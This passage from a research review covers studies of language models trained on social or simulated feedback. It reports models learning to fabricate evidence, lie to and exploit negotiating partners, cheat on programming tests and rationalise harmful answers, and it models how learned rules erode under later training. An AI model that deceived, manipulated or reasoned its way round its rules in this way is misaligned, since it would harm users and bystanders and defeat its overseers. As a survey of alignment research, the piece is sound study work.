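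Safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with GPT-4o-mini stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's. A developer who looks only at average behaviour could easily miss this kind of harm.

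Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, but later research suggests that real users' approval can also reward the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to earn "love" reactions, which people often give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real users gave an above-average share of thumbs up to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The share was well below average when a conversation had actually distorted users' values or actions, which supports asking people again once they know the outcome. But the share was still above average when users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they still believed it and saw nothing to regret.

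Persuasion training gives the clearest recent example of a model learning to lie. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in cases from London's historical Old Bailey court. Training rewarded the models mainly for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. When that belief started at 10%, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of these may have been mistakes rather than lies.

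Training a model to spot fabrications made it nearly perfect at that task but hardly reduced its use of deceptive and coercive tactics. Directly penalizing such tactics cut them by 55% to 72%, but also led to smaller gains in persuasiveness. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts.

### Why each agent's own reward favours defection

In a social dilemma, agents that each pursue their own reward end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), two agents, Alice and Bob, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Alice's reward and the second is Bob's.

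| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Suppose he cooperates with probability $q$. Cooperating then earns her $3q$ on average, and defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Defecting earns $1 + q$ more, so it is better for her however likely Bob is to cooperate. The same is true for him, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

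Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Alice's previous move, she earns 30 over ten rounds by always cooperating and only 14 by always defecting. But ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Until Bob learns to respond to Alice's choices, her training favours defection.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play ten rounds against themselves, with each agent rewarded for its own score. All of them ended up greedy, including those that often cooperated at first. The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game where two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins. A hidden rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether each coin is worth 10 points or 1 to an agent. The agents average 50 points each if the one who values the coins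 more gets them all, but 27.5 if both demand everything.

A small model trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. In some games, the small model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins. The larger model, which was set to reason only briefly, accepted the claim.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the incentive

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced. It assumes that other agents seek their own reward and favour the actions that pay them best. An agent's advantage, $A$, is how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes Alice's action at turn $t$ more likely in proportion to her own advantage, $A_t^1$. Advantage Alignment uses

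$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

where $A_t^2$ is Bob's advantage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term and $\gamma$ gives recent turns more weight.

Suppose that cooperating costs Alice 1 and benefits Bob by 3, so $A_t^1 = -1$ and $A_t^2 = 3$. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If Alice's advantage in the only previous round was 2, the new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.43. The total is 1.43, so training encourages her to cooperate. If her previous advantage was −2, the total is −3.43, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than it would without the new term. Alice therefore learns to base her decision to help Bob on how well earlier rounds went for her.

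The table gives average rewards per round for Qwen-2.5-7B agents in Trust-and-Split. It includes a simpler alternative training method that rewards each agent for the two agents' combined score.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined score | Combined score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined score | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
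| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Combined score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the combined score did best together but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost some of the benefits of cooperation but were much harder to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained a new, self-interested agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because exploitation didn't improve its score.

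The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs in Trust-and-Split still produced greedy agents, and an attempt with another model family, OLMo, ended up producing malformed text. These agents also took advantage of more generous partners (last row of the table), so they learned something closer to reciprocity than to kindness.

### Can one cooperative agent change the others?

Interaction can also spread cooperation without further training. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a team version of the prisoner's dilemma in which five agents discuss each move and then vote. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a stronger model, Kimi-K2, and placed one copy among four untrained teammates. In scenarios the copy hadn't trained on, the cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. A control model fine-tuned on general reasoning had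 much less effect.

When the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%, so its arguments seem to account for much of the rise. But the test isn't conclusive. With four silenced seeds, the rate was just 50%, even though four agents who all vote to cooperate would always outvote the fifth. Either the restriction changed how the seeds voted, or the figure also counts an opposing team without seeds.

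Some cooperation remained after Hsing and colleagues replaced three seeds with untrained agents, though it fell from 100% to 82.5%. The new agents could see the result of the previous round, so they may partly have been continuing a pattern rather than acting on a principle of cooperation.

A small minority of trained agents was less effective when agents met only in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents trade to survive, populations made up entirely of trained agents completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained ones. Untrained agents completed 34.8% of trades with one another when no trained agents were present and 38.2% when half the population was trained. The benefit was larger late in the simulation, with rates of 17.9% and 55.3%.

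The same mechanism can spread bad behaviour. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent to argue for defection and put it among untrained Llama agents, and cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. The untrained agents' weights didn't change in any of these experiments. But if a developer used such discussions as training data, as Stable Alignment does, one persuasive agent could influence the final model's values.

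### Who bears the harm?

In the Old Bailey experiment, a false claim does the most harm to the defendant, who isn't in the scene. Only the juror's belief affects the reward, so a wrongful conviction counts as a success. El and Zou's customers are in the scene, but they choose a pitch and never receive the product, so nothing that happens to a misled buyer can lower the model's score.

Putting the victim in the scene isn't enough to prevent exploitation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit. The trained seller became less honest, and with one training method the average price exceeded the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. The buyer could have refused but often agreed to a loss. Training both sides for their own profit didn't produce a fair balance either. They reached fewer deals, and the total benefit fell by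 up to 14% of what was available.

To avoid teaching a model to deceive or exploit, a simulation has to reduce an agent's reward when it harms others. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested this with simulated merchants in an online marketplace. The merchants made up product claims freely when lying had no penalty, but much less often once customer complaints reduced their sales. The complaints were an imperfect signal because some satisfied customers also complained by mistake. Tit-for-tat works in a similar way, because an agent that exploits its partner loses the partner's cooperation in the next round.

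This protects only people who can respond. Two sellers trained with Advantage Alignment might cooperate by keeping prices high, at the expense of customers who aren't part of the game. MATRIX has an advantage here because it can include people outside the conversation and checks for harm directly. In the washing-up quarrel, a developer who rewards messages that get the dishes done may produce a model that is good at shaming flatmates. Adding the humiliated flatmate to the scene would help only if the humiliation lowered the model's score.

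## Does conduct learned from social feedback survive later training?

Developers rarely stop training a model once it behaves well. A model that has learned to write tactful messages may next train on programming tasks, where an automatic test checks only whether the code works. Such training can reward conduct that earlier feedback discouraged. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model of evolution to study how long learned conduct lasts. The social feedback it studies comes from people, not simulated characters, though the formulas would work with any source of rewards.

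### Copies that live or die together

Suppose many copies of an assistant get a request to share a document that may be confidential. Each copy either sends the document, which completes the task, or withholds it, which follows a rule. People then reward one of these actions. Copies that took the rewarded action produce a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none. Brennan and colleagues call such a population a lineage and assume that the same action is rewarded for every copy in a generation. Economists have used such models since 2011 to explain traits such as risk aversion, according to a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

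Say that sending earns the reward in 80% of generations. A copy that always sends does better than one that sometimes withholds. But if every copy always sends, the lineage dies out the first time people reward withholding, which takes five generations on average. If a share $f$ of the copies sends, each successful copy leaves $m$ new ones, and sending earns the reward with probability $p$, the long-run growth rate is

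$$p\log(mf) + (1-p)\log(m(1-f))$$

This is highest when $f = p$. The table shows the calculation for ten generations in which sending earns the reward eight times and each successful copy leaves two new copies.

| Share of copies that send | Chance that a single copy earns the reward | Size of the lineage after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 times the original |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 times |
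| 90% | 74% | 4.4 times |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct |

With an 80–20 split, a single copy earns the reward 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but the lineage grows faster than with any other split. If people never reward sending in some situation, the best share of sending there is zero, so the same formula covers both trade-offs and strict rules.

The result depends on the same judgment applying to every copy. If a different user judges each copy, and the users judge independently, the lineage grows fastest when every copy takes the more popular action. A platform-wide policy is closer to a single shared judgment than ordinary user ratings are.

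### Task only, fixed weights or experience

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to choose. A task-only agent always completes the task. An agent with fixed weights compares the value of the task, $u_T$, with the importance of the rule, $u_C$, and completes the task with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)$$

where $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ are the weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. An agent that learns from experience instead counts how often it has met a situation ($n$) and how often completing the task earned the reward there ($k$). Starting from a neutral belief, it completes the task with probability

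$$\frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

The researchers tested these agents in 144 invented situations with different values of $u_T$ and $u_C$. In the 60 situations where the rule was most important, completing the task never earned a reward. Task-only lineages lasted 1.6 generations on average. The best fixed weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. With these weights, an agent is more likely to break a rule when the task is worth more. For a rule of importance 2.5, the chance of a violation is 0.5% when the task is worth 1, 29% when it is worth 3 and more than 99% when it is worth 6.

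The learning agent's formula doesn't include the value of the task, so the urgency of a request doesn't affect its chance of breaking the rule. After 100 encounters in which people always rewarded following the rule, that chance is 1/102, or about 1%. With more experience, the rate at which the agent chooses each action converges on the rate at which people reward that action, and its expected loss of growth shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of generations. It overtook the fixed weights after about nine encounters per situation. After about 139, its loss of growth was one fifteenth of theirs.

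Even then, in one simulated run, the learning agent broke the rule more often than the fixed-weight agent in 20 of the 60 situations with a strict rule. The learning agent also starts with a 50% chance of breaking the rule in a new situation, unless it treats that situation as similar to one it knows.

### How fast does task-only training reverse the lesson?

Suppose that people have rewarded the rule $h$ times in some situation, and the agent then goes through $n$ rounds of training that reward only the task. Its chance of a violation becomes

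$$\frac{1+n}{2+h+n}$$

This reaches one half when $n = h$, so it takes 100 task-only rounds to reverse 100 rounds of human feedback. Likewise, an agent that starts with 100 task-only rounds needs about 100 rounds of human feedback before it follows the rule half the time.

Violations start much earlier. If someone checks one copy per round, they are more likely than not to have seen a violation after about $\sqrt{2h\ln 2}$ task-only rounds, where $h$ is the number of earlier rounds of human feedback. That is 12 rounds for $h = 100$, and only 37 for $h = 1{,}000$. If they check 100 copies at once, and $h = 100$, they are more likely than not to see a violation in the first task-only round.

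These figures are for an agent that never forgets. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent with limited memory, whose chance of completing the task moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome after each round. Even if endless human feedback has reduced its chance of a violation to zero, $n$ task-only rounds raise it to $1 - 0.9^n$, which passes one half after seven rounds. Limited memory helps an agent follow people who change their minds, but the agent's good conduct lasts only as long as human feedback continues.

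### Small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the same 144 situations, using "human" rewards generated by a formula instead of by people. The networks trained for 20,000 generations with these rewards and then for 3,000 task-only generations (about 21 per situation). Some learned to predict which action would earn the reward, while others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. Networks with replay kept training on their whole history, while the others trained only on the newest observation. The table shows the average chance of a violation in the 60 situations with a strict rule.

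| What the network learned | Replay | Violations after task-only training |
|---|---|---|
| To predict the rewarded action | Yes | 12% |
| | No | Over 99% |
| To repeat its own rewarded actions | Yes | 0.01% or less |
| | No | 100% |

The prediction network with replay behaved much like the theoretical learner. After about 14, 139 and 1,389 encounters per situation, reversal took 15, 129 and 1,197 task-only rounds. Without replay, reversal took one round each time.

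This test is easier than it sounds because replay keeps training the network on the old human-style rewards during the task-only phase. The result therefore supports mixing old feedback into later training, but it doesn't show that a lesson lasts without it. The network that repeated its own rewarded actions looks safest in the table, but it broke the rule 69% of the time when the value of the task rose to 6, twice the highest value in training. The prediction network broke it 9% of the time, though results at that value varied a lot between runs.

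Brennan and colleagues have only proposed the equivalent experiment with a language model. They would give an openly available model tasks that conflict with a rule, train it on human evaluations and then on task rewards alone, and repeat the experiment with the training order reversed. They would compare training with and without replay, and measure how soon the model breaks the rule.

### What happens in language models

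Other researchers have tested whether the effects of alignment training survive later training, but none of the experiments below began with simulated social scenes. The results depend heavily on what the later training rewards.

Good conduct lasts when later training supports it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would protect a model whose later training encourages cheating.

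Even harmless training on unrelated material can weaken good conduct. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) took two alignment-trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them further on such material. Misaligned behaviour rose back towards its original level in both. The rise was smaller in the version that had first gone through model spec midtraining, an Anthropic method that trains a model on synthetic documents about its intended values before training it on examples of good behaviour. The experiment was a single run, and other evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites research in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason.

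Later training that rewards breaking the rules is the hardest test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b five rules, including to avoid serious harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy that had never learned the rules. After 120 steps, the two hardly differed. The delay was about as long for a model whose rules did not include avoiding harm, so the rule against harm doesn't explain the delay.

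Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The copy without the rules reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. So the model had not simply forgotten its rules. In Brennan and colleagues' terms, it had stopped treating the request as a situation that the rule covers. Their formulas rule out this failure by assuming that agents recognise each situation.

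Some of the earlier training survived outside the behaviour that later training rewarded. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with the rules learned to cheat there too, but on unfamiliar written tasks they cheated only about half as often as the original model. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found a similar pattern at OpenAI. They rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and fairness in synthetic conversations, then trained it to give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell by 0.26 on two health tests and by 0.10 on three broader alignment tests. A comparison model's scores fell by 0.33 and 0.36 respectively. But that model had received no reinforcement learning, so long reinforcement learning on almost any task might have had the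 same effect.

Replay has had mixed results in language models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested several methods for preserving safety while a model learns a new task. The best was DER, which trains on stored earlier examples along with the new ones, and it worked even when much of the new data was harmful. Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the rules, but this did not reduce cheating on programming tasks. Their questions were single exchanges, while the cheating took place over many steps of programming. Replay may therefore have to cover the situations in which later training rewards bad conduct, as it did in the small networks.

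This suggests that developers who use simulated scenes should keep the records and add new scenes that resemble the later tasks. Simulated feedback is easier to keep producing than human feedback, but continuing to use it also keeps the simulator's mistakes in training. Persistence isn't always desirable. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments on opinions, the training sequences that made a political leaning hardest to remove would have made a mistaken one just as hard to remove.

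### When is a fixed prohibition better?

An agent that has learned a norm always has some chance of violating it, whereas a prohibition, as Brennan and colleagues use the term, makes an action impossible whatever the agent experiences. They treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a strong starting belief, which they express as a number of imaginary past occasions on which people rewarded following the rule. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. The last column is for the case where the designer was wrong and people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time.

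| Starting belief | Expected violations by one copy | Chance that 100 copies never violate | Chance that 100 copies survive if the rule is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 imaginary occasions | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 imaginary occasions | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% sure, until the first exception | 0.001 | 91% | 0.5% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

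A prohibition is clearly better than a learned norm when people never approve of the action and one violation could end the deployment, for instance by leading a regulator to shut it down. Helping someone rob a cash register may be such a case. A learned norm is safer when people disagree about the action or change their minds. For example, a prohibition on naming a flatmate in the group chat would prevent some humiliating messages, but it would also block a message thanking a flatmate for washing up.

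In the model, an agent with a mistaken prohibition dies the first time people reward the forbidden action, which happens after 20 encounters on average. This penalty is harsher than usual, since people seldom withdraw an assistant for one needless refusal. Brennan and colleagues also consider a milder version in which a copy that wrongly refuses keeps half its offspring. Always refusing is then the best policy as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. An agent can follow this policy while keeping count of how often people reward the task, and start completing it only once its estimate passes one half. After 100 rounds of human feedback in favour of the rule, such an agent would get through 100 task-only rounds without violating it, whereas the ordinary learner would probably violate it within 12.

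Making an action impossible for a language model is difficult. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the rule against serious harm was as explicit as a prohibition, but the model had learned it through training, and further training taught the model to argue its way around it. A developer can enforce some prohibitions outside the model, for example by denying an assistant access to confidential files. No such barrier can stop a model from writing a cruel message, so tact has to remain a learned norm.
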